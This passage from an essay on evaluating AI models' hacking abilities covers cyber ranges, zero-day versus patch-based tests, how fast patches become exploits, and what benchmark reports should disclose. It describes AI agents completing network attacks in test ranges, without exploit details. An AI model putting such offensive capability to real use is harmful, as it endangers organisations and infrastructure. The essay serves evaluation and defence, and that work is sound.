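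A range result measures how much of an attack a model can complete, regardless of who knew of the flaws it used. An agent might succeed using stolen passwords, careless configurations and old flaws, all of which attackers use in real networks. The result is strong evidence that a model can combine many steps, but it supports a claim about zero-days only if the agent had to find a flaw that the range's builders didn't know of. Whether the range had active defenders also matters. Sanabria assumes that Booz Allen's network test had none, and cautions that a good score doesn't mean a model can hack any company.

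Once a model beats the hardest range, the result is only a lower limit on its ability, and testers can't use the range to measure how much better the next model is. Models now reach this point quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites the co-founder of a security company, who says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Testers can add harder ranges, or report the time, cost and reliability of each success, which still vary when every model can finish.

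### Which flaws matter most for harm

Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers don't really need zero-days, because years-old flaws still let them run code on other people's machines. As of September 2026, Sanabria knew of no increase in zero-day use and little evidence that attackers commonly used AI to create zero-days. Google's counts of detected zero-days through 2025 also show no steady rise.

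Patching is the main defence against known flaws, but it doesn't work against a flaw with no patch. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a secret flaw that a spy agency has found. The agency can attack any of them, including a hospital that installs every update on the first day, but it attacks only 20 to avoid discovery. Six months after a patch is released, 5% of the organisations still haven't installed it, and criminals who scan the internet for old copies can attack those 500. In this example, the flaw leads to far more victims once it is known, but an attacker can choose any of the organisations as a target only while it is a zero-day.

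An attack on one power grid could do more damage than attacks on hundreds of small offices, so more victims doesn't always mean more harm. But attackers don't always need zero-days for important targets. In October, when it launched a programme to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) wrote that state-sponsored groups had spent years gaining footholds in exposed systems, whose defenders were severely short of resources.

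AI may increase the danger from known flaws even when defenders use it. Anthropic acknowledges that its partners in Project Glasswing found many vulnerabilities but did not reduce cyber risk enough. When a flaw they find is fixed, the patch becomes public, and attackers can now turn some patches into exploits within hours. Organisations that install updates slowly could therefore face more usable exploits than before.

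For these reasons, tests that start from a patch or description deserve the most weight in judging near-term harm to ordinary organisations. Tests that search for unreported flaws matter more for well-defended targets and for the worst cases. Sanabria expects attackers to avoid extra work unless they are forced to do it, but much faster patching would force them, and that could change the balance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the threat grows as agents get better at both finding and exploiting flaws, so a model that is strong at both deserves more concern than either score alone would suggest.

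### What a benchmark report should state

"One-day" and "zero-day" are too ambiguous to classify a test. Readers can classify it themselves if the report gives these facts:

- when a bug report, fix, CVE record and exploit for each flaw first became public, and whether the vendor knew of the flaw and had released a fix when the test began
- the exact model, its knowledge cutoff and its release date
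- everything the agent received, including any description, location, patch, crashing input or reference documents
- what else the agent could reach, such as the web, version history or grading files
- the version of the target, whether the source code was available, and which defences were on
- what counted as success, from a crash to full control of a machine, and whether a different flaw also counted
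- the number of attempts, the limits on time and money, and the total cost including failures
- whether safety filters were on, and how the testers scored refusals
- what people did, including choosing the target, building the harness and stepping in during a run

A report on a search for unreported flaws should also give the number of programs searched (including those where the agent found nothing), the number of distinct flaws reported, and the share of those flaws that the programs' developers confirmed. It should state which definition of "zero-day" the testers used and how they checked that the flaws met it.

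For Tern, the core of such a report could be one sentence: "Given the patch but no web access, the agent used the flaw the patch fixes to run its own code on the January 2026 release in three of ten attempts, with the standard defences on."
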